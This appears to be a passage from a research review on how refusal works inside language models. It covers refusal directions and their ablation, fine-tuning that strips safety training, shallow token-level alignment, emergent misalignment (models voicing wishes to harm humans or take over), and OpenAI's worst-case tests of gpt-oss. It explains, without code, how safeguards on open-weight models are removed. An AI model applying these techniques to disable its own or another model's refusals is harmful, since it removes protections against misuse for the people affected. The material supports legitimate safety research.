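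The directions in a cone could still all belong to one mechanism, so Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions that work independently. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Ablating one leaves the other unchanged at that point in the network, but later layers compute new activity from what remains, and that activity can contain less of the second direction. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this whichever of the two directions they ablated. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the other about as strong in every layer.

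Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that passed the test and still controlled refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, cancelling more of these directions together removed more refusal. They take this as evidence that refusal has several distinct mechanisms.

A model with several mechanisms for refusal can stop refusing when only one is removed, possibly because their effects add up. For example, if refusal needed a total signal of 10 and three mechanisms contributed 4 each, removing any one would leave 8, too little for the model to refuse. The numbers are only illustrative, but the explanation fits the finding that the effects accumulate.

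Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evidence for separate mechanisms. They searched for all their directions using the same target replies, which they had generated with the original averaged direction. This may have steered the search towards variations on one mechanism. They also cannot rule out that their search missed other regions that control refusal.

### Recognising harm and declining to help

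Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the average difference between the two groups reflects both how harmful the request is and how the model is about to respond. Arditi and colleagues note that the direction they compute from this difference might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Separating harm from refusal requires cases where only one is present, such as harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

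Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds of case from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They examined the models' internal activity at the last word of the user's request and at the last of the markers that follow it, which signal the start of the model's reply. At the end of the request, the activity grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model went on to answer looked like other harmful requests. At the later position, it grouped by whether the model would refuse. When the researchers left out the markers, Llama 3 refused only 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96.0%.

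Zhao and colleagues then computed one direction for harm at the earlier position and another for refusal at the later one. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, but the harm direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen 2.

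Those results could still arise if the harm and refusal directions represented the same concept. To test this, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Judging a request harmful therefore required the agreeable answer. For harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harm direction pushed these answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The refusal direction therefore seems to affect whether the model declines a request without changing whether it classifies the request as harmful.

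Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, until the models complied with new ones. The measured signal for harm hardly changed, regardless of the number of examples. The signal for refusal also changed little, so fine-tuning may act on a later step, in which the network turns that signal into words. That would fit the proposal that fine-tuning disrupts a routing mechanism near the output.

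Later work has found the same split between harm and refusal in newer models. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) covers six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Researchers could detect harmfulness in the models' activity during the reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal was concentrated at the start of the answer. *HARC* (2026) reports that the similarity between the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B varies by layer. In layers where the two directions are almost at right angles, an input can trigger one without the other.

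Studies disagree about when the refusal direction forms. Arditi and colleagues compared four chat models with their base models and found that harmful requests moved a base model's activity along the chat model's refusal direction about as much as they did in the chat model. They concluded that safety training reuses a direction produced by pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, got a different result with OLMo-3-7B. The direction computed from the base model had a similarity of only 0.155 to the one in the finished chat model, which is higher than unrelated directions would give but suggests a weak precursor. The similarity never rose above 0.155 across 13 successive versions of the model from late pretraining.

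The two studies used different models, and Arditi and colleagues tested whether base models respond along the chat model's direction, while Reblitz-Richardson compared the directions themselves. Both results would make sense if pretraining teaches a model to recognise harm and post-training then builds most of the link from recognition to refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* supports the first part of this explanation, because it found that harmfulness is already readable in base models.

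Reblitz-Richardson also tested how refusal relates to a model's broader moral judgement. In OLMo-3, cancelling the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero, while the model's score on moral judgement barely changed (0.73 against 0.75). The low starting rate weakens this evidence. He then swapped parts of the model's activity between 42 matched pairs of requests and found that refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the directions that carry moral content. A less direct comparison suggested that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B draws on moral content more broadly, so the narrow link may not hold for every model family.

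### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, for example because a question is too vague, they cannot open a file, or they have no body and so no favourite food. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen families. These included refusals over crime, hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities, as well as mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

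In Gemma, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Refusals on safety grounds grouped together, apart from refusals over missing information or ability. Even so, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together as the strength of the added direction increased. The wording of the refusals differed by direction. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person led to replies about not being human, and the one from incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion.

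At the strengths used in the paper's main results, the models refused almost everything, including 93% to 100% of harmless requests in Gemma. When refusal rates are that high, any two directions that work at all will look alike. The paper reports a similar trade-off at lower strengths, which is better evidence that the directions have similar effects. Even at high strength there are exceptions, such as the direction from incomplete questions, which produced refusals only about half the time in Qwen.

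When Joad and colleagues cancelled the direction computed from safety refusals, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined 30% to 50% of the requests in the groups unrelated to safety. On a test pool that mixed all 11 groups, cancelling the direction from any one group usually reversed fewer than a quarter of the refusals. Cancelling a direction computed from all the groups together reversed most of them, so the groups must have something in common.

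The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many simpler features, few of which are active at any time. They found a small core of features shared by all 11 kinds of refusal, plus many others specific to one or a few kinds, such as legal disclaimers. If each refusal direction is a different blend of the core and some specific features, the directions can point different ways and still have similar effects when added to the model's activity.

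Wrongful refusals of harmless requests may be the hardest refusals to reduce to one direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that the activity behind them spreads over more dimensions than the activity behind refusals of harmful requests. Yet Joad and colleagues found that cancelling the safety direction brought wrongful refusals close to zero, so cancelling one direction can apparently stop a behaviour even when the activity behind it spans more than one dimension.

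### What "mediated by a single direction" means

Arditi and colleagues claim that, in each chat model they tested, a single direction mediates refusal, meaning that it is a step on the path from a harmful request to a refusal. The evidence is strong, because cancelling the direction mostly stops refusal and adding it produces refusal. The evidence covers plainly harmful requests and 13 models available by 2024, with up to 72 billion weights. They describe the result as an existence proof and warn that it may not hold for larger or later models. Whether developers can train models to resist having the direction removed is a separate question.

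Refusal has more than one direction, despite the phrase "the refusal direction". Wollschläger and colleagues found many that work, and the Llama 2 results show that instructions in the prompt can restore much of a model's caution after a direction is removed. A single direction also doesn't cover every kind of refusal, since models that lose their safety refusals may still decline a question because it is incomplete. The direction is probably not the model's whole representation of harm, because models can still classify a request as harmful when their refusal behaviour has changed.

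Most of these complications matter little to someone who wants to remove refusal from an open-weight model, because they need only one direction that works and can leave out the system prompt. A developer trying to make refusal durable would have to protect every direction that controls it, and Wollschläger and colleagues cannot say how many remain undiscovered.

Developers could still use a model's surviving ability to recognise harm. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it that performed about as well as a dedicated safety filter. In Qwen 2, the detector caught 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments, compared with 17.8% for the filter. But anyone running a downloaded copy can leave out the detector, as they can any other filter.

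## Why refusal comes off so easily

Developers put a lot of work into post-training, yet training on ten examples or cancelling one direction can undo the refusal it teaches. Researchers have proposed four explanations. Post-training may add a thin layer of behaviour over abilities that it leaves in place. It may change little beyond the first few words of an answer. Refusal may depend on a small share of the weights. Or refusal may be one trait of the assistant persona, in which case removing it could change the rest of the character.

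### A wrapper over existing abilities

It is hard to tell what fine-tuning does to the abilities of a commercial chat model because nobody has a full list of them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, therefore worked with small models whose abilities they controlled. In one experiment, they trained a model to count the a's in a string, with almost no practice on b's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a.

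The model could have learned to count b's properly. Instead it tended to keep its old skill and add a correction. If $f(x)$ is the number of a's in the string $x$, the shortcut is

$$g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1$$

Jain and colleagues call the added step $g$ a wrapper. The model now failed when asked to count a's, but a simple test could still recover the number of a's from its internal activity. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons (the network's processing units) brought back the old counting skill and made the new skill worse.

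A second experiment came closer to refusal. The researchers pretrained models to write simple English stories, then fine-tuned them not to include plot twists. After one version of this training, a classifier found twists in only 12% of a model's stories. A comparison model that had never seen a twist in pretraining also scored 12%, so the figure may partly reflect the classifier's mistakes. The two models looked the same, although only the first had the ability to write twists. The researchers then trained both to write them. After 30 steps, the first model produced twists in 56% of its stories and the comparison model in 31%. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the comparison model had caught up.

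For a chat model, $f$ would be the ability to answer a request and $g$ a step that replaces the answer with an apology when the request is harmful. Removing $g$ doesn't require teaching the model anything, which would explain why minutes of training are enough.

The evidence for wrappers in chat models is indirect, since counting letters and writing short stories are very different from refusing to help with fraud. Jain and colleagues also found that stronger fine-tuning could erode the original skill, particularly when it was of little use for the new task. Light fine-tuning therefore commonly produces a wrapper, but heavier training may change more of the model.

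### The first few words of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines where in a reply safety training has its effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Xiangyu Qi also led the 2023 fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, which used the same requests.

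They then gave the requests to base models. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers began the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the share fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary writing, a reply that opens with an apology rarely goes on to provide what was asked, and a model learns this pattern in pretraining. A developer can therefore get most of the visible safety by making the apology likely, without changing how the model continues after it.

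The arithmetic of a reply shows why this leaves a model exposed. The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its opening $h_1$, multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{\text{rest}} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The product is 0.0009, so the model looks safe. If anything raises the first factor to 0.9, the product becomes 0.81, although nothing about the rest of the answer has changed.

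Qi and colleagues explain why training tends to produce this. People who write sample conversations don't normally write a reply that starts helping with a crime and then breaks off. In the later rounds, when the algorithm rewards or penalises the model's own replies, a model that already opens with an apology almost never produces a harmful continuation, so the algorithm almost never penalises one.

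Llama 2 and Gemma chat models differed from their base models in the probabilities they gave to the words of harmful answers, and the difference was far larger at the first few positions than later on. When researchers supplied the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

The same pattern appears during fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were much larger at the opening words of the compliant replies, which were unlikely under the original model, than at later words. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

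When the training was repeated with a limit on how far the probabilities of the first five tokens could move, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 4.6% of requests instead of 88.9%. This is strong evidence that changes to the opening words cause the collapse, although someone who has downloaded the weights can train without the limit.

Developers can make refusal deeper. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns back to a refusal. When given the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the new model answered harmfully in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staging the safety training differently also helped. Averaged over three models, the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale.

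But the deepened Llama model still lost its refusal after fine-tuning on harmful examples, although its scores were lower than the original's in several tests. Shallowness explains why six updates are enough, but it can't be the only reason refusal is removable, since refusal that extends further into the answer can be removed too.

### About 3% of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched for refusal in the weights of two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion weights. Refusing takes general skill. Before a model can decline to list the steps of a fraud, it has to understand that the request is for steps and that fraud is a crime. So the researchers scored every weight's importance to refusals and to ordinary answers separately, and selected those that mattered only to refusals.

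In one 7-billion-weight model, about 3% of the weights were important to refusals but not to general ability. Setting them to zero raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 0 to over 90%, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. Removing the weights most important to refusals, without sparing those that also support general ability, lowered accuracy to about 35%. Much of what the model uses to refuse is therefore also part of its general ability, and only the part that can be removed without much damage is small. Fewer than 100 of the 4,096 independent directions that a matrix can act along, or about 2.5%, were specific to refusal, which fits with a low-rank LoRA add-on being able to remove it.

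Fine-tuning does not seem to depend on overwriting this 3%. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important to safety while they fine-tuned the smaller model on ordinary, harmless instructions. After training on 100 examples, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests whether none or 48% of its weights were frozen, and with 89% when 67% were frozen. Freezing made a clear difference only after training on ten examples, where it cut compliance from 53% to 23% at the highest setting. They detected refusals by stock phrases, which probably overstates compliance at every setting.

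They guess that fine-tuning creates new routes through the network that bypass the old safety mechanism. If so, the 3% figure helps explain why deleting weights can remove refusal cleanly, but it does little to explain why fine-tuning can. The figure also comes from one model family.

The findings about the wrapper, the opening words and the small share of weights are largely compatible. The wrapper could consist of a few weights that mostly change the first words of an answer, which would fit all three. Cancelling the refusal direction would then be another way of switching off the wrapper. None of this gives any reason to expect a model to change in other respects when it stops refusing.

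### Refusal as part of a character

In the persona account, as Marks and colleagues describe it, post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a network can already play. They note that others discussed the idea earlier, including Andreas and janus in 2022. They add a rule for predicting the effect of training. Each example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that request.

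The rule gives another reason why ten examples affect refusals of hundreds of other requests. Someone who willingly helps with ten assorted crimes will probably help with an eleventh. A toy calculation shows how quickly the probabilities can shift. Suppose the network initially assigns a 99% probability to a scrupulous Assistant, who would help with a given crime 1% of the time, and a 1% probability to one who would help with anything 90% of the time. One example of helping multiplies the odds of the second character by 90, which raises its probability from 1% to about 48%. A second example raises it to about 99%. Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't quite support the literal version of this picture, in which fine-tuning only updates beliefs about who is speaking.

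The account can also explain the finding about opening words. Once a reply has begun helpfully, it most likely comes from a character who is complying, and the network continues as that character. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models to describe themselves as absolutely obedient and to open every answer with agreement. The share of harmful replies rose from 0% to 79.5% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 83.6% in Gemma, which seems to support the account. But when the researchers limited how much fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of a reply, the shares were only 8.1% and 9.1%, so the new self-description seems to have had little effect without the new opening words.

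Unlike the other accounts, the persona account predicts that removing refusal should also shift traits such as honesty, caution or tone. It treats the removal as a change of character, and a person who stops objecting to fraud has usually changed in other ways. If refusal is a separate mechanism, those traits should stay roughly the same.

### Do other traits change?

The best-known evidence that narrow training can change a model broadly is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code.

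Marks and colleagues explain this with their rule. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more likely. In support, they cite work in which the user explicitly asks for insecure code. The training examples contain the same code, but writing it now shows only that the Assistant follows instructions, and the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. They also cite a study of GPT-4o that found an internal feature that controls the effect and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

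The size and reliability of the effect are less settled. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven across test questions. They could use a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training to partly predict its score on that question afterward. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines whether the effect is robust.

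Writing insecure code is also different from failing to refuse. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) covers a closer case, in which researchers trained models to stop refusing on one chosen subject. Their safety behaviour got worse on other subjects too, especially those whose internal representations overlapped with that of the chosen one. Extra training on the affected subjects restored most of the lost behaviour, while refusals on the chosen subject stayed low.

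A spread from one kind of harmful request to another is still a change in refusal, so a better test of the persona account would look at behaviour that has nothing to do with refusing. Fafuła ran such a test in July 2026 (*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*). He compared two open-weight models, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with copies of each whose refusal direction someone else had removed. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed bundle of analysts' notes and a debate about a company on the Warsaw stock exchange, then bet on whether the share price would go up or down.

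Each of the four models made 5,400 decisions, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks with five repeats, for a total of 21,600. The original models never refused the task, so the loss of refusals can't explain any difference between an original and its stripped copy. Weekly prices are also nearly impossible to predict, so a steady difference would reflect inclination more than skill.

| Change from original to stripped copy | Gemma | Qwen |
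|---|---|---|
| Share of bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

In each family, the stripped copies bet on a rise more often than the originals in 16 of the 18 weeks, whether the market was going up or down, but they predicted the market no better. They followed the required format as reliably as the originals, apart from a small decline in Gemma, so general damage to the models is an unlikely cause. Stated confidence moved in opposite directions in the two families, though Gemma's shift was tiny.

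This evidence is limited, since it comes from a draft by one independent researcher and covers a single task, a single role and copies made by a single third party. Fafuła preregistered three predictions, and only the rise in optimism held up as registered. He drew up the list of doubt words after the run, so the result based on it is exploratory. He also had to discard two earlier sets of data, one because the paired models stored their numbers in different formats and the other because an outdated formatting file had garbled the instructions to a stripped copy. These mistakes had produced findings that looked publishable, so some reported side effects of removing refusal may be similar artefacts.

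*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports a smaller sign of change. Removing the refusal direction moved a model's scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and following instructions by at most one point. Its score on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell by 7.1 points. The drop might mean that the model's character became less truthful, or that correcting a false premise uses some of the same internal mechanisms as declining a request. The modified model did better in some summaries of court documents, where it kept crucial details of the offence that the original left out.

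Arditi and colleagues concluded that cancelling the direction had minimal effect on other capabilities, and the three stable scores are consistent with that. But ability tests can't show whether the character has changed. On the persona account, the network holds the knowledge and any sufficiently educated character can draw on it, so replacing a scrupulous chemist with an unscrupulous one need not lower the score on a chemistry exam. Optimism, doubt and truthfulness are better indicators of character, and the evidence, mostly from single studies, points to modest changes in them.

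### Side effects without a character

Modest changes don't establish the persona account either, because cancelling a direction can disturb other traits for a purely geometric reason. Suppose that a model represents caution along a direction $\hat c$ of length 1. If directional ablation turns the activity $x$ into $x'$, the amount of caution that remains is

$$\hat c\cdot x' = \hat c\cdot x - (\hat c\cdot\hat r)(\hat r\cdot x)$$

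The last term is the side effect. It vanishes only if the two directions are at right angles or the activity has no component along the refusal direction, and harmless requests usually have some. Take a component of 1.4, the average for harmless requests in the earlier example. If the overlap $\hat c\cdot\hat r$ is 0.1, caution drops by 0.14, and if it is −0.1, caution rises by 0.14. The same operation could therefore have opposite effects on two model families, as it did on their confidence scores. Fafuła proposes measuring this overlap but has not done so. Lost refusals were also found to spread further between subjects with overlapping representations, which is the kind of result we would expect if this explanation is right.

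The persona account doesn't easily explain the market results. The stripped models were more optimistic and used fewer words of doubt, but their confidence fell in one family and rose in the other. Together, these changes don't describe a recognisable person. In Gemma, the stripped copy bet on rises more often while reporting slightly lower confidence. A defender could reply that each family has its own alternative characters, or that the change affected how the models play a fund manager and left the Assistant alone. Either could be true, but an account that allows any combination of changes predicts very little.

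There is also positive evidence that refusal is a local mechanism. Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models contain a small fraction of features with no counterpart in the base model, under 1% in one study, and that these often relate to refusal. If post-training only selected a character that was already there, we would have less reason to expect new features. Marks and colleagues allow for a version of their account in which training adds something like a content filter, which checks the network's output whichever character is speaking.

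One of their observations fits such a filter well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making a biological weapon, in a text with no user or Assistant, and it changed the subject every time. If this behavior belonged only to the Assistant, it should not have appeared there.

Marks and colleagues also had the same model continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide whether the Assistant got a task it tends to prefer or a harmful one. The model wrote the result leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The base model, over many variations, typically split about evenly. A filter that blocks harmful text doesn't explain this as easily, since it wouldn't obviously affect a coin flip. The Assistant's preferences seem to have influenced text that the Assistant wasn't writing. Marks and colleagues don't think these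 observations settle how broadly the persona account applies.

### Recognising harm and complying anyway

When fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, its internal signal for harm hardly changes, so the model still registers a request as harmful and then carries it out. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal strengthens as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is clearest when researchers interrupt the answer with the markers that normally open the Assistant's turn, and is much fainter in the words of the answer itself.

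A person who knows that a scheme will ruin people and helps anyway usually has a worse character than one who hasn't noticed. That reasoning may not apply to a network, which needs to represent harm to predict what villains, victims and judges will write. Recognising harm is then knowledge, like chemistry, and could stay the same whichever character is speaking. So the fact that a model still recognises harm after its refusal is removed is no evidence of whether the Assistant has kept its scruples.

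Cancelling the refusal direction barely changed OLMo-3's moral judgement score, and other models that had lost their safety refusals still declined many requests for reasons unrelated to safety. These results suggest that the models lost one habit, with some scattered effects on judgement and tone.

If the persona account is right, fine-tuning on harmful examples should be more likely than directional ablation to change a model's character. Ablation gives the network no examples of the Assistant's behaviour from which to infer a new character, whereas fine-tuning repeatedly shows it an Assistant that recognises harm and helps anyway. To test this, researchers could use each method on a copy of the same model until both copies refuse equally rarely, then compare their honesty, caution and moral judgement. A larger and more coherent change in the fine-tuned copy would favour the persona account,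 while similar small changes in both would favour a local mechanism.

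## What a stripped model can do, and who uses one

Someone planning harm needs answers that are correct as well as compliant. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* combines the two in an estimate of a model's effective dangerous capability:

$$\text{effective capability} = \text{compliance} \times \text{accuracy}$$

Compliance is the share of dangerous requests a model tries to answer. The toolkit's makers, at the safety organisation FAR.AI, measured it with 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They measured accuracy with nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on neighbouring subjects, taking whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability as its answer. This gives a score even to a model that would have refused, so accuracy measures knowledge separately from willingness to answer.

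The formula shows why removing refusal matters more in a stronger model. Suppose two models each comply with 5% of dangerous requests before tampering and 95% afterwards. If the first has an accuracy of 0.35, its effective capability rises from about 0.02 to 0.33. If the second has an accuracy of 0.75, it rises from about 0.04 to 0.71. The FAR.AI researchers found that the gap in effective capability between the original and the stripped copy widened with model size in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 500 million to 405 billion weights.

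The estimate is crude. Guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so a model that knew nothing but complied 95% of the time would still score about 0.24. Choosing the right letter is also much easier than writing a plan that works. The researchers would have preferred a test of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they knew of none and thought publishing one could be a security risk.

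### Ability lost on the way past refusal

Getting past a refusal can itself make the answers worse. This is hard to measure with harmful requests, because only an expert can judge a weapon recipe and the original model won't supply one for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless questions in biology and mathematics. They then got past the new refusals in eight ways and checked the answers against the known solutions. They expressed the loss as a share of the original accuracy:

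$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

Prompts that heavily reworked the question stopped the models from refusing but reduced their accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. This is a relative loss, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. Another method got past refusal nearly as well and reduced accuracy very little. Some methods recovered almost all of the original accuracy, so the training to refuse had apparently left the ability in place.

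Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that the average capability loss from jailbreaking closed Claude models fell from 33.1% for the weakest model tested to 7.7% for the strongest.

These losses came mostly from tricks in the prompt. Someone who has changed the weights can ask the question plainly, so the remaining risk to accuracy is damage from the change itself, which varies by method. The FAR.AI researchers found that cancelling the refusal direction preserved the quality of ordinary answers better than fine-tuning did.

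### Original and stripped models on security work

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how removing refusal affects useful work by giving the same computer security tasks to original models and their stripped copies. The main pair came from Google's Gemma 4 family and had 31 billion weights each. A second pair, from Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 family, had 27 billion weights each and did only some of the tasks. Other people had made both stripped copies by removing the refusal direction.

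All the tasks were defensive. The models had to determine whether a piece of code contained a security flaw, classify the flaw, and find the faulty lines. The Gemma pair also had to write a repair. Each request came in three wordings. One used ordinary code-review language, another added that the reviewer had permission to inspect the code, and the last used professional security terms such as exploitability.

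The original and stripped models scored nearly the same on the simplest task, judging whether code was vulnerable. The original Gemma was right 58.4% of the time and the stripped copy 57.2%, where a coin flip would score 50%. In the Qwen pair, the stripped copy scored slightly higher. The stripped copies in both families were better at finding faulty lines, though accuracy was low. The stripped Gemma's first guess was right 10.1% of the time, against 9.0% for the original, and the stripped Qwen's was right 7.0% of the time, against 4.1%.

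The gap was widest in repairing Java programs, where Li and colleagues tested each Gemma model on 59 real flaws, each in all three wordings, for a total of 177 tasks.

| Stage the repair reached | Original Gemma | Stripped copy |
|---|---|---|
| Usable repair in the reply | 29.9% | 67.8% |
| Repair could be applied to the code | 24.9% | 65.0% |
| Repaired program compiled | 9.0% | 32.8% |
| Known attack no longer worked | 1.7% | 6.8% |
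| Program passed all tests | 1.1% | 3.4% |

The stripped copy made six full repairs and the original made two. The stripped copy gave 120 usable replies and the original gave 53, so about 5% of the stripped copy's usable replies led to a full repair, compared with 4% of the original's. With so few successes, those rates are indistinguishable. Removing refusal mainly raised the first factor in the formula, how often the model answers, and left the second roughly unchanged.

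The wording of the request explains much of the difference in usable replies. The original Gemma gave 32 usable repairs out of 59 when the request used ordinary language, 13 when it mentioned permission and 8 when it used security terms. The stripped copy gave about 40 with each wording. With the ordinary wording, which Li and colleagues also tried on Python and C programs, the original did slightly better on full repairs, with 15 out of 195 against the stripped copy's 10.

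The two pairs didn't always move in the same direction, and Fafuła found the same with share-price forecasts. Li and colleagues also compared ready-made files, so anything else the files' makers changed would affect the results. Models that locate a flaw in one try out of ten are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a much stronger model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, which gives little idea of what a determined attacker could do with a modified copy. OpenAI therefore tested modified copies of gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes this worst-case testing, in which the tester removes a model's refusal, trains it for a dangerous task and then measures what it can do.

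The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Anyone able to do so would gain little from the release, and anyone with less skill or money should achieve less. The researchers were therefore testing the kind of attacker for whom the release would matter most.

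OpenAI first removed refusal by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, held up.

#### Biology

The researchers then trained the model to do well on biology, using specialist material and a web browser. They tested it on four sets of questions and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier in 2025, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 without refusals. When the open-weight models refused, the researchers used prompts to get round the refusals.

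| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point ahead | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Behind | Level with all three, within noise |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Behind | Clearly ahead |

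Refusal can hide a model's ability. On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned copy beat the expert baseline of about 20%. But on questions about errors in published protocols, the fine-tuned copy stayed below the expert baseline even after training aimed at that weakness.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, so a copy of gpt-oss that was generally weaker than o3 even after this training should be below it too.

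OpenAI's two accounts of the test differ slightly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks o3 first on practical knowledge, while the paper puts the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead. The paper used a nearly finished version of the model and the card used the final one, which may explain the small difference. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also tested the fine-tuned model. On its automated tests, the model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The model card, which also covers longer tasks and manual probing by SecureBio, rates the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

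#### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and it remained 3 points behind o3. In simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to carry out several steps in sequence, no model succeeded without hints.

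The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusal could not help. It failed for other reasons, such as giving up on promising approaches, wasting time on slow commands or misusing its tools. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published software for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not.

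#### The decision to publish

OpenAI did not rely on refusal as a safeguard when it assessed the risk of releasing gpt-oss. It asked whether the model would be dangerous in absolute terms after fine-tuning to remove its refusals and improve its skills. It also asked how much the release would add to what other open-weight models already made possible, which is known as marginal risk. An internal advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, so OpenAI judged the marginal risk to be small.

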